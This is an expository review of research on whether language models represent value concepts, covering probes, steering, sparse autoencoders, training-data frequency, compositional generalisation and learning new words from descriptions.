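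That still leaves 88 per cent of the direction unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself, before the model resolves it. It could also largely reflect style, since his dilemmas were short stories and his other sentences were plain statements. He found that this difference in style made the dilemmas cluster apart from the single foundations. The models' training text also presumably included many conflicts between care and authority, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can combine two ideas that never appear together in its training data.

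### From definitions to stories

A probe for courage might simply detect the word "courage" and others that often appear near it. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested for this by training probes on abstract discussions of a value and then trying them on stories. They used six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and curiosity. (The list also has satiety and rest, which are hardly value concepts in the sense used here.)

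For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences that had to name it and 400 on unrelated subjects. A model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored each word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. Zhang and colleagues trained the probes to predict these scores from the activations.

In one example of a concrete event, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. Nobody mentions curiosity, but a probe for curiosity should respond. In all six models, the probes responded more strongly to stories about their own value than to stories about other values. They also responded to the reasoning behind decisions that involved their value. Three newer language models rated the stories separately, and their ratings agreed closely with the probes' responses.

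This readout is more convincing than the usual one because the probe has to work on a very different kind of text from the kind it was trained on. It resembles the new-case test, except that the stories were new only to the probe. The models had surely already read about thousands of curious children. "Correct" also meant agreeing with other language models, which may share the same mistakes. The Reddit posts are better in this respect because people labelled them, but ordinary posts are not the hard cases on which a shortcut would fail. None of the three studies includes a case like the parent who calmly stops speaking to a child for a month.

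### What a probe can learn by itself

Every probe in these studies learned from labels the researchers supplied, so some of its accuracy may come from the labels and not from the model. Several controls indicate roughly how much.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) show that a probe can perform well while relying very little on the model. They trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on seven models. For each concept, they used thousands of pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair imitated the same sentence from an old book, but only one contained the concept. In a pair for ambition, one character says he aims to reach a million followers, while the other only wants the followers to see something.

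They averaged the numbers that Llama-3-8B assigns to each word before it does any processing, and a probe for ambition reached 87 per cent accuracy on these averages. Probes on the last word's activations in later layers reached just over 90 per cent. A probe could therefore get most of this accuracy on these short passages from word choice alone. Similarly, Reblitz-Richardson's probes for the smallest OLMo model already scored at least 94 per cent at its first layer.

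Longer texts separated the two explanations. Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model write 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences contained the concept. Averaging all the words so far obscured the concept, but probe scores on the model's processed activations rose at those two sentences and fell again afterwards. The model had computed information about ambition that was missing from the average of the words.

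Abdelwahab and colleagues also limited the size of the probe. A normal probe for Llama-3-8B has 4,096 adjustable numbers. With only 40, the ambition probe was still right at least 75 per cent of the time, so the activations must already have contained much of the information it needed.

Abdelwahab and colleagues then trained probes on scrambled labels, and accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. They took this as evidence that the original probes were not learning the concepts on their own. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tested the new probes against the true labels. A probe trained on random labels would do no better than chance on that test, however capable it was. The control task that Barez and colleagues recommend is more informative, because it measures how well a probe can learn the random labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that some of the accuracy may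 come from the probe rather than the model.

The cleanest control in these studies is an untrained network. Reblitz-Richardson applied his method to 37 snapshots of the smallest OLMo model, the first taken before any training. Using the same sentences and labels each time, the probes were 51 per cent accurate on the untrained model, 73 per cent after 1,000 training steps and 97 per cent after 5,000. If the 32 pairs of sentences had been enough to teach the probes the foundations, accuracy would have been high from the start. The probes also relied on something the model had learned from its training text, even if that was only which words tend to go together.

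### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models along the moral directions while the models answered a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, and fell when they steered the other way. These directions pass a version of the use test, at least in the layers that Yu and colleagues chose because they responded most clearly. But the questionnaire measures which concerns a model endorses, and a model could use a direction to endorse loyalty without using it to recognise a betrayal.

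Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing recognition. They steered a model while it read a story, then asked it whether the story was related to a given value. When the model had been undecided about a story, steering it towards equality made it more likely to say that the story involved equality, and steering it away made it less likely. Steering also shifted the model's choices between two courses of action. Of the three studies, this one provides the best evidence that a model uses a value representation to classify things.

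Steering had no such effect on abstract passages about the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be stable anchors that steering does not easily move. A simpler explanation is that the model was already nearly certain about the abstract passages, so steering had little room to change its answers. They had removed the stories on which the model was too certain but kept the abstract passages, so the two tests were not comparable.

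The evidence that the model uses the directions is weakest for Reblitz-Richardson's. He tried deleting and adding them in the larger OLMo model and got some of the expected changes, but he calls these checks preliminary because he did not compare them with changes along random directions. If a random change of the same size has the same effect, the results may only show that the intervention disrupted the model.

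Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran that comparison on features unrelated to morality. When they suppressed three features at once in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 72 replies filled up with placeholder text instead of content. Random pushes that distorted the activations equally did this in only 6 of 2,400 replies, so the effect depended on which features were suppressed, not just on the size of the push. The random pushes still did damage, shrinking the model's vocabulary by about a third. The usual checks for broken output missed even worse damage than that.

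They also found that a feature's name can be misleading, because the texts that activate a feature most strongly do not reliably predict what changing it will do. One feature was most active on texts in which an AI explains that it is only an AI, so the obvious label was "AI self-disclaimer". When they turned the feature up, the disclaimers disappeared, and at some settings the model started to write like a contemplative philosopher.

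Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find narrower features within the moral foundations. In one Llama model, care split into physical suffering and emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to each foundation's direction moved the questionnaire scores more than steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases. The features therefore affect moral answers, but it is less certain that a feature labeled "emotional distress" represents emotional distress.

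### How many examples make a representation?

None of these studies compares models that had many examples of a concept with models that had few. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by counting what is in the training text. It studies facts, using three models whose training text is public: OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

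Suppose a model has to complete "Miles Davis plays the". A middle layer holds an activation **s** for Miles Davis, and the last layer produces an activation **o**, from which the model predicts "trumpet". A lot of complicated processing happens in between. For some relations, though, a simple formula gives almost the same result:

**o** ≈ W**s** + **b**.

The table of numbers W and the list of numbers **b** are the same for every musician. Researchers call such a relation linear. Merullo and colleagues estimated the formula from eight examples per relation, then used it to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would output "guitar". They measured causality, the proportion of such edits that work, and counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if its causality was above 0.9.

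They also counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as a musician and an instrument, appeared in the same stretch of training text. Across 24 relations, the correlation between this count and causality was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. Counts of either half by itself predicted causality less well. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Three models are too few to tell whether larger models generally need fewer examples.

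The thresholds held for both early snapshots and finished versions of the OLMo models. OLMo-7B needed about as many co-occurrences when trained on 41 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) as when trained on two trillion. In the larger amount of text, 1,000 co-occurrences is one per two billion tokens. The number of examples seems to matter more than their share of the text.

A model can also know a fact without a linear representation of it. After seeing a few sample questions, OLMo-7B correctly answered 84 per cent of questions about which constellation a star belongs to. But its causality for that relation was only 44 per cent, and the stars and constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues write in their summary that linear representations form consistently above the threshold, "but not exclusively". In their conclusion, they make the stronger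 claim that frequencies below a certain threshold will not produce them. The summary's claim is safer, especially since they measured a correlation and did not change any model's training data.

They did not test value concepts, and it is not obvious how they could have. Mentions of France and Paris are easy to count, but an example of informed consent may not contain the word "consent" or any other fixed phrase, as when a novelist describes a surgeon explaining the risks and waiting for an answer. The formula also differs from the moral directions because it links two items, whereas a direction for cruelty measures how much cruelty is present. These findings therefore don't show that a model needs a thousand examples of fairness.

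The constellations suggest that a model could encode some usable information about a rare value concept without following a simple linear pattern, so an ordinary probe might miss it.

Merullo and colleagues also used how linear a relation was to estimate how often its terms had appeared in the training text. For single terms such as "The Beatles", their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70 per cent of the time. This might one day help outsiders find out what text a company's model was trained on, but it is not yet much use for rare terms. For the constellation of the star Arcturus, the estimate was 346 times too high, so the method could not show that a model's training data contained hardly any examples of something.

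### Toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo-1B on ordinary web text mixed with different proportions of toxic posts from the message board 4chan. The more toxic text a model was trained on, the more cleanly its representation of toxicity separated from its representations of other things.

The models trained on more toxic text also produced more of it. But when Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on some 4chan data achieved a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than those trained on none. Their representation of toxicity gave the researchers something precise to steer, though it did not by itself make the models behave better or worse.

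This gives some support to Hume's remark that a gentle person cannot form an idea of real cruelty, since a model that has seen little nastiness in training seems to have a less distinct idea of it. But ordinary web text also contains plenty of insults, so even the model with the cleanest training data had examples. The experiment compares models that had few examples with models that had many. It does not directly test a model that had none, which would require removing the concept from the training text.

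### Rare concepts in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can look for rare concepts without labels, but it has its own training data and can miss concepts that the model represents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) described some of the largest sparse autoencoders of the time, which split the activations of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million features. Templeton and colleagues found that the more often a concept occurred in the training data, the more likely it was to have its own feature, and that larger autoencoders included rarer concepts. Claude could list every London borough, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

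Later in 2024, Muhamed, Diab and Smith found in *Decoding Dark Matter* that sparse autoencoders trained on text from a narrow subject area picked up rare concepts in that area better than general-purpose ones did. A researcher looking for a model's concept of informed consent might therefore do better to train a sparse autoencoder on medical and legal texts. But if the model had never seen such texts, the researcher would again be supplying the examples.

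Even a concept with its own feature may be only partly represented by it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier findings that a feature can silently fail to activate on some cases it should cover because other features respond to them instead. A feature for cruelty might respond to cruel parents and cruel jailers but not to cruelty to animals, if a separate feature responded to animals. A researcher who looked only at the texts that most strongly activated the cruelty feature would have no reason to notice the gap.

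## Can a model form a new value concept by combining concepts it has?

Ryder explained speciesism by comparing it to racism. The comparison works for readers who already understand unfair discrimination and know something about how people treat animals. A model whose training text covered both subjects, but never together, would have to combine them itself. Fodor's claim that clusters don't combine implies that neural networks should be bad at this. Researchers have often tested whether models can combine concepts, but mostly with coloured shapes, pictures of animals and simple commands, so applying their results to values takes some work.

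### Recognising a class from its attributes

*Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) describes a program for recognising kinds of animal that it has no training pictures of. The program learns to detect general attributes, such as shape and colour, from pictures of other things. A person then describes the new animal by its attributes, and the program looks for pictures that fit. To test this, the researchers matched more than 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal to a table of 85 attributes. Recognising a class without training examples is called zero-shot classification.

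Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, described a general version in which the program scores a case on each attribute, then picks the concept whose description is closest to those scores.

A program might recognize speciesism by combining concepts it already has. Suppose it has three detectors, one for harm, one for group membership given as the reason for the harm, and one for a non-human victim. It was trained on many cases of racism and of cruelty to animals, but none of speciesism. In a new case, a laboratory director approves a painful experiment on chimpanzees, saying that he would never allow it on people but that these are only apes. The detectors are imperfect and give the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.7).

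| Concept | Harm | Group membership given as the reason | Non-human victim | Squared distance from the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty to animals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Racism | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Speciesism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

For speciesism, the squared distance is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.14. This is the smallest of the three distances, so the program correctly picks speciesism, even though it had no training examples of it.

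If the program has no detector for group membership, cruelty to animals and speciesism both become (1, 1), and the case is at a distance of 0.10 from each. More examples of cruelty to animals would not help, because the two concepts would still have the same description. Palatucci and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every class has its own description. A missing part is therefore a much larger problem than a missing combination, because it requires a new column in the table and not only a new row.

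Palatucci and colleagues also worked out how many attribute errors the method can tolerate, which depends on how close the descriptions are. Speciesism and cruelty to animals differ in only one attribute, so a single bad score can make the method confuse them. If the second score had been 0.4 instead of 0.8, the case would have been closer to cruelty to animals (distance 0.26) than to speciesism (distance 0.46).

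The test of this method used brain scans of nine people, who each thought about 60 things, such as a bear or a screwdriver. Online workers had answered 218 questions about each thing, for example whether a person could hold it. The program learned to predict these answers from the scans for 58 of the things, then had to tell the other two apart. It was right 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With attributes based on which words tend to occur together in a large body of text, it was right only 69.7 per cent of the time. A modern language model gets far more information from text than those word counts provided, but the result suggests that the choice of attributes matters a lot.

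In all of this, people did the combining, since somebody had to write (1, 1, 1) next to "speciesism". The moral classification also depends more on the detectors than the arithmetic suggests. A detector that learned about group membership from cases of racism would have to treat species as a group in the same sense, and whether it is one is more or less what Ryder and his critics disagree about. If nobody at a factory farm gives a reason for how they treat the pigs, the detector may score the farm near 0, which would classify it as ordinary cruelty, although Ryder would surely call it speciesist. The surgeon who saves a child before a dog would probably be classified as speciesist, because the table has no column for whether the reason was good.

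### Networks that know the parts but not the whole

A neural network normally has to learn the parts from its data, rather than being given a table of attributes, and put them together in new ways. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. Lake and Baroni introduced an early and influential test of it, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). The network has to translate commands such as "walk twice" into a series of actions. For the hardest tests, they removed particular combinations from the training data.

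*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes one of these tests. The network is trained on commands that use "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations, but "jump" appears only as a command by itself. The network is then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The standard networks of the time failed badly, although a person who hears that "dax" is a verb can understand "dax twice and then dax again" without knowing what daxing is.

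*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that Dessì and Baroni got better results with a different kind of network. The network got 69.2 per cent of the "jump" commands right and 56.7 per cent of those with "around right", another combination missing from training. It got 100 per cent when they chose the test commands at random. They first suspected that the network had learned only some of the rules for combining words, but its errors did not fit that explanation.

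Lake and Baroni (2023) later tried to repair the failure with meta-learning, one of several such attempts listed in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024). In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks to practice learning new ones. This gives it examples of combining, though not of the missing combination itself. A language model's training text contains many examples of people combining ideas, so it may provide some of the same practice by accident.

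*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports consistent evidence that networks encode information in separable parts, and discusses why they still often fail on new combinations. In earlier experiments, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. One possible explanation is that networks learn to separate the parts only for the combinations in their training data. If so, a researcher could find a clear direction for "unfair discrimination" and another for "animal" in a model that still could not combine them.

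### Small blue circles

The chimpanzee example assumed that the detectors work, but examples of racism and cruelty to animals alone could not have trained them. Because the victims are always human in the first and never in the second, a detector for group membership could get every training case right by detecting whether the victim is human. It would then give the chimpanzee case a low score, and the program would label the case cruelty to animals. Adding ordinary robberies to the training examples would help correct this, because the victims are human but the robber usually doesn't care what group they belong to.

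The program would then learn from three kinds of harm (robbery, racism and cruelty to animals) and be tested on a fourth. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used the same layout with circles. They trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked them for small blue ones.

At first, the generators drew something like one of the familiar circles, usually the one that shared the more noticeable property with a small blue circle. For example, if red and blue were very different but the two sizes were similar, the generators tended to get the colour right and the size wrong. Some learned to draw small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, but others did not.

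Park and colleagues then tried two other ways of getting small blue circles out of the same models. They steered the model towards blue, or exaggerated the colour in the prompt beyond ordinary blue. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. The models could already change colour and size separately, even when an ordinary prompt did not get them to do so.

A more extreme case involved photographs of celebrities. The training data had no women wearing hats, and after two million training steps, the model still typically produced a woman without a hat when asked for a woman in one. Steering the same model produced a woman in a hat.

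A wrong answer to a plain question is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot represent a combination. Successful steering shows that the concepts are separate enough for a researcher to combine them, but it doesn't show that the model combined them without help, since the researcher supplied the blue or the hat.

Park and colleagues also found that image generators have more trouble separating color from shape when training descriptions leave out the color. They trained generators on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, but removed the word "red" from some of the descriptions of red triangles. The more descriptions they changed, the redder the generators' "blue triangles" became, turning purple and eventually completely red. They compare this to strawberries, which people seldom describe as red. When they asked an advanced image generator for a yellow strawberry, it drew a red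 one. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) similarly found that leaving out information about the parts during training makes image generators worse at new combinations.

People who write about unfair discrimination seldom mention that the victims are human, because readers assume it. A model could easily learn "human" as part of the concept and then fail to represent "unfair discrimination against pigs". It might instead represent discrimination among humans with pigs present, or ordinary cruelty to pigs.

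When half of the descriptions were incomplete, ordinary prompts for blue triangles still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated prompts worked in all five after about 1,000. So the model had separated the concepts better than its pictures suggested. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are very simple, whereas many real ones are relational. Cruelty, for example, involves someone who causes suffering, someone who suffers, and the first person's attitude to the second.

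### Which combinations training has to include

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that training a network on more combinations of concepts helped it handle new combinations much more than training it on more pictures of the same ones. In one test, a network learned to recognise three digits in three colours from six of the nine combinations. Its accuracy at recognising digits was nearly perfect on those six and fell by about 78 per cent on the other three. In a related test, networks trained on up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations, and their accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent on new ones.

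The number of combinations used in training also changed how the networks represented the parts. When the networks were trained on fewer than a tenth of the possible combinations, probes could not reliably read the parts from the activations. With between a quarter and three quarters, probes read the parts perfectly, but the networks got only 60 to 80 per cent of new combinations right. Above three quarters, the networks usually got more than 90 per cent right. A model can therefore have concepts of discrimination and animals that probes read perfectly and still handle the combination badly.

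Above three quarters, the representations became close to additive. The activation for a red square was roughly a piece for "red" plus a piece for "square", whatever else the network had been trained on. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the pieces add up exactly and are sufficiently independent, seeing each value, such as "red", in two combinations is enough to classify all the rest. With ten kinds of wrong and ten kinds of victim, a model with this structure would need examples of only 20 of the 100 combinations. But it must already have the structure, and their networks usually needed many combinations to develop it.

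The same researchers went further the next year. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what must be true of any model that combines concepts reliably. They required that a simple readout trained on any suitable set of combinations should get all the others right, and that training it on a different suitable set should not change its predictions. For concepts that are either present or absent, they proved that standard training can achieve this only if the representation has the form

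**z** = **u**₁ + **u**₂ + … + **u**ₖ,

with one piece for each of the *k* concepts. Changing one concept must also move the activation at right angles to changing any other. In the same setting, a representation with both properties is guaranteed to work.

One of their suitable sets consists of a starting case and *k* others that each differ from it in exactly one concept. Robbery can be the starting case in the example of speciesism, with the attributes (1, 0, 0). Racism differs from it only in the reason and cruelty to animals only in the victim. A harmless encounter between people, (0, 0, 0), differs only in the harm. That makes four kinds of case out of a possible eight, and the activation for speciesism follows from three of them:

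speciesism = racism + cruelty to animals − robbery.

In terms of attributes, this is (1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1). If a model's representations were additive in this way, the first three rows of the table would determine where a case of speciesism belongs, without anyone having to write the last row.

Real models meet these conditions only partly. Uselis and colleagues measured how well a sum of pieces accounted for the activations of several families of image models. The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with higher scores were also better at recognising new combinations. The directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles, with an average similarity of about 0.1. Reblitz-Richardson's directions for moral foundations overlapped more, although he measured them differently and in language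 models. The proof also requires perfect reliability, but a model could be useful without it.

Other proofs allow more complicated relationships between the parts, but need particular combinations to occur in training. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) treats a scene as a hierarchy of hidden variables, each of which depends directly on a few others. A model can handle a new scene if, for every variable, the required inputs have appeared together in some training example. To handle a peacock eating rice, for example, it can learn what it needs about birds and rice from a chicken eating rice. The fewer inputs each variable has, the easier it is to find them together in other examples.

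*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) has a similar theorem for language models that reason in steps. Under the theorem, familiar skills will combine on a new problem if training included a compatible example at each point where they meet. In the paper's experiments, after skills were removed from the training data, restoring them one at a time was not enough for longer problems. The models also needed examples of the skills used together.

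The evidence is less clear on how much model size helps. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that increasing data and model size was enough for models to generalize to new combinations, as long as the training data covered the possible tasks well. *COGITAO* (2025) found no noticeable improvement on visual puzzles between models with 1 million and 25 million parameters. But modern language models are far larger, so this is weak evidence about the largest ones.

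Ryder arrived at the concept of speciesism by analogy, and analogies may be harder to learn than other combinations. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at combining facts but not consistently better at drawing analogies, and some were worse at drawing them. Adjusting how quickly the deeper models learned largely fixed their difficulty with analogies, which suggests that these models could draw analogies but were hard to train to do so.

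### How new is a zero-shot case?

Many zero-shot results are less impressive in light of the training data. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, is a zero-shot classifier in the sense that it can classify pictures into categories nobody specifically trained it to recognise. But it learned from an enormous collection of captioned pictures from the web, many of which presumably showed those categories. Uselis and colleagues cite Udandarao and colleagues (2024) for the finding that a model's performance often depends on how frequently a concept appeared in its pretraining data. If so, the apparent skill of models at handling new concepts comes partly from having seen those concepts in training.

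Combinations of concepts are much rarer than the concepts themselves, even in very large datasets. Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives and nouns occurred together in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures, and found that most pairs never did. For example, melted apples are rare, although apples and melted things are each common. Adding more web pages would mostly add more examples of common combinations, such as red apples.

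The same caution applies to a language model that recognises speciesism without any examples in the prompt, because it has probably read the word and arguments about it many times. To show that the model combined the parts itself, a researcher would have to search the training text for the combination as well as the word. Merullo and colleagues' counts of facts suggest that it would also help to know how often each part occurred, because a failure might only mean that one part was rare.

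### When consent turns an injury into surgery

Speciesism is a favourable example because its meaning is roughly the sum of its parts. Many value concepts don't work like this. A stranger who cuts someone open commits a terrible crime, but a surgeon who does it with the patient's consent may save their life. Consent largely changes what kind of act it is, rather than making the cut slightly less bad.

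Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory explains why this is a problem. They studied kernel models, which are simplified versions of neural networks that are easier to analyse mathematically. With two parts, such a model can learn any answers for the pairs in its training data, but for a new pair it can only add a value for each part:

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

Suppose the training data rate three acts from 0 (fine) to 10 (terrible). A haircut with consent gets 0, a haircut without consent gets 2, and cutting someone open without consent gets 10. If the model learns from the haircuts that consent subtracts 2 from the score, it will give surgery with consent a score of 10 − 2 = 8, nearly as bad as cutting someone open without consent. The right rule is closer to multiplication, with consent reducing the wrongness of either act to about zero.

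Bribery has the opposite problem. Giving a friend a watch is acceptable, and so is sending a judge a letter about a case through the proper channels. A model that judges an act by adding up its parts would wrongly classify giving that judge a watch as acceptable too.

*Learning by Analogy* supports much the same conclusion. If how wrong an act is depends directly on both consent and the seriousness of the injury, its theorem guarantees success only if the model has already seen serious injury together with consent, which is the combination in question. For concepts of this kind, the theorem covers new surroundings, such as a surgeon operating on a ship, but not the moral effect of consent itself.

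Adding up the parts can still produce more complicated behaviour when there are more than two. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested a task in which a context cue determines which of two features gives the right answer. Consent works partly like such a cue, because it shifts what matters most from how badly an act injures someone to whether the act is good for them. A kernel model can in principle learn this kind of task if it has seen the cue with each feature, even if it has never seen some pairs of features.

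They also trained several kinds of deep network on image-based versions of this task. The networks did better than chance when only a few pairs of features were missing, but worse than chance when a whole block of pairs was missing. In that version, the cue alone predicted the answer in two thirds of the training data, and the networks relied on it too much. A model could similarly learn that anything people agree to is fine, which would work for most haircuts and operations but not for duels.

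Even when the value of a combination is just the sum of its parts, a model may get the total wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave models pairs of numbers to add, and in one version every training pair included a zero. The models memorised some of the pairs instead of relying entirely on the rule, so they underestimated new sums. In one example, a kernel model would answer about 3.3 for 3 plus 2. Deep networks made the same kind of error. Similarly, a model might recognise that an act is both a lie and a betrayal, but judge it less harshly than the two together deserve.

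These kernel models cannot infer that A is equivalent to C after learning that A is equivalent to B and B to C. Equivalence depends on how two things are related, and the models can only add up a value for each thing. This matters for fairness, which often requires treating equivalent cases alike.

None of these experiments used value concepts. The closest evidence is Reblitz-Richardson's work on moral dilemmas, where the directions were mostly not mixtures of the two conflicting concerns. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models, and they think other ways of learning could overcome the limits they found.

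A language model's training text would probably contain cases much closer to surgery than a haircut is. Suppose someone removed every operation from the text but left the tattoos, and that a tattoo scores 0 with consent and 6 without it. Adding up the parts would then give surgery a score of 10 − 6 = 4. That is much more accurate than 8, but the model would still rate the surgery as fairly bad.

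## Can a model learn a value concept from a description or from indirect evidence?

A model that has never read about an operation might rate surgery as fairly bad, but a single sentence could correct it, such as "A surgeon may cut a patient open if the patient agrees." People learn many value concepts from explanations like this. Some people who picked up Ryder's leaflet in Oxford in 1970 presumably had no concept of speciesism before reading it and were applying the concept to their food that same day.

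People also learn value concepts that nobody explains to them. For example, a new employee may work out what her colleagues consider unfair by noticing which decisions they complain about.

A language model can get a description of a value, or indirect evidence about it, from its training or from its prompt, the text a user gives it along with a question. Training changes the model's weights, so what it learns stays available in later conversations. A definition in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so a model that applies it has a useful ability but may not have learned anything lasting.

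### New words and one example of use

Recent slang makes a good test because a model cannot have read a word that first appeared after its training text ended. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 language models on 4,271 new Korean words and phrases, each dated by its first appearance. The models' training text ended at different dates, called cutoffs, between 2021 and 2026, so a word could be old for one model and new for another.

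Given only the word, commercial models with a published cutoff correctly defined 34.8 per cent of the words from before their cutoff. For later words the figure was between 10 and 13 per cent, depending on how strictly Kim and colleagues defined "later". The models seem to have guessed many of these from the parts of the word. Commercial models defined 19.5 per cent of the later words whose parts made the meaning clear, but only 1.9 per cent of the opaque ones. Korean has many opaque words, such as one for a sudden awkward silence that keeps just one syllable from each of three longer words.

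Kim and colleagues then added one sentence that used the word without defining it. Commercial models could now define 39.8 per cent of the earlier words they had previously failed to define, and 25.8 per cent of the later ones. The figure for later words better measures learning from a single use, because a model may have already seen an earlier word in training and needed the sentence only to recall it.

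Some of the improvement could also be luck. When Kim and colleagues repeated part of the test on four models with less randomness in the answers, the two runs agreed on individual words 79 to 88 per cent of the time. A model that failed to define a word might therefore have succeeded on a second attempt without any help. The marking was also uncertain, because another language model marked the definitions and, for those written with the help of a sentence, agreed with a human marker 72 per cent of the time.

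The models did much better when they only had to choose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence. Commercial models got 85.9 per cent of these right for words they could not define. They could sometimes succeed by ruling out the other three, so this is weaker evidence that they understood the word. But defining a word is a demanding test, and many people who use "cruel" correctly would struggle to define it.

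Kim and colleagues supplied definitions only to test whether the models could then work out how a word had been formed, for instance by blending two others, so their results don't show how well a model can apply a definition. The definitions raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for later words and 3.3 points for earlier ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. That may be right, but a definition is also less informative when the model already knows it. For words the models had already defined correctly, supplying the definition raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

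Searching the web is closer to learning from a description, because the results may include one. For words that appeared after its training cutoff, GPT-5.6 Sol defined 23 per cent from the word alone, 42 per cent with one sentence and 70 per cent with web search. Claude Sonnet 5 defined 11, 42 and 65 per cent in the same three conditions. These figures come from only about 55 words per model, and a model that finds a dictionary entry can copy it.

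A new word also rarely names an entirely new concept. One Korean expression from 2024 translates as "badge acquits, no badge convicts", which reads like a complaint about unequal justice. A model that already represents unequal justice only has to connect the expression to that concept. In terms of the five kinds of absence, the model's training text lacked the name but contained instances of the concept.

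### Real concepts under invented names

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, put descriptions of concepts into the training text. They chose 500 concrete concepts, such as dog, and 500 abstract ones, such as love. They looked up facts about each in ConceptNet, a large public database of general knowledge, and replaced the real names with invented ones. If the invented name for a dog were "morvil", the model might read that a morvil can run.

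Yao and colleagues continued pretraining four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on sentences like this. They then tested the models on differently worded sentences, so the models could not succeed just by repeating a memorised sentence.

Models learned a concept less well when they were trained on it alongside similar concepts than alongside dissimilar ones. When Yao and colleagues trained the largest model on a concept together with the 100 least similar ones, it gave the correct completions an average probability of 0.89. With the 100 most similar concepts, the average was 0.78. For GPT-2 Large, the oldest model, it fell from 0.76 to 0.58.

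Value concepts tend to resemble one another, so a model that learned them from short definitions might mix them up. Descriptions of racism, sexism and speciesism, for example, have a lot in common. When Yao and colleagues trained a model further on unrelated text, the concepts it had learned most strongly also tended to fade most. A company that taught a model a value from descriptions early in training therefore could not assume that the model would still have it at the end.

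The models learned facts about morvils and could restate them in other words, but the test did not require them to recognise a morvil from a description of something barking at a postman. They may also have had little to learn, because a model that reads that morvils run, have four legs and get fleas could conclude that "morvil" is another word for "dog", a concept it already has.

### A new word in a frozen model

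Neologism learning teaches a model a new word without changing the model's existing weights. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, applied the method to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They added an entry for a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers in that entry.

In each training example, a user asked an ordinary question and then used the new word to request a certain kind of answer. To teach a word for flattery, Hewitt and colleagues paired the question with a flattering reply to imitate and an ordinary reply to avoid. They used 700 questions with three replies each, and nothing in the examples defined the new word.

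They measured success by how much of the gap between the model's normal replies and the training examples the new word closed:

share of the gap closed = (score with the new word − normal score) / (score of the examples − normal score).

Another model scored replies for flattery from 1 to 10. Gemma's normal replies averaged 1.6 and the training examples averaged 8.5. With the new word, Gemma closed 103 per cent of the gap, which gives a score of about 8.7, slightly above the examples. Across seven concepts, including short answers, refusals and wrong answers, it closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap. The worst result was 36 per cent, for long answers.

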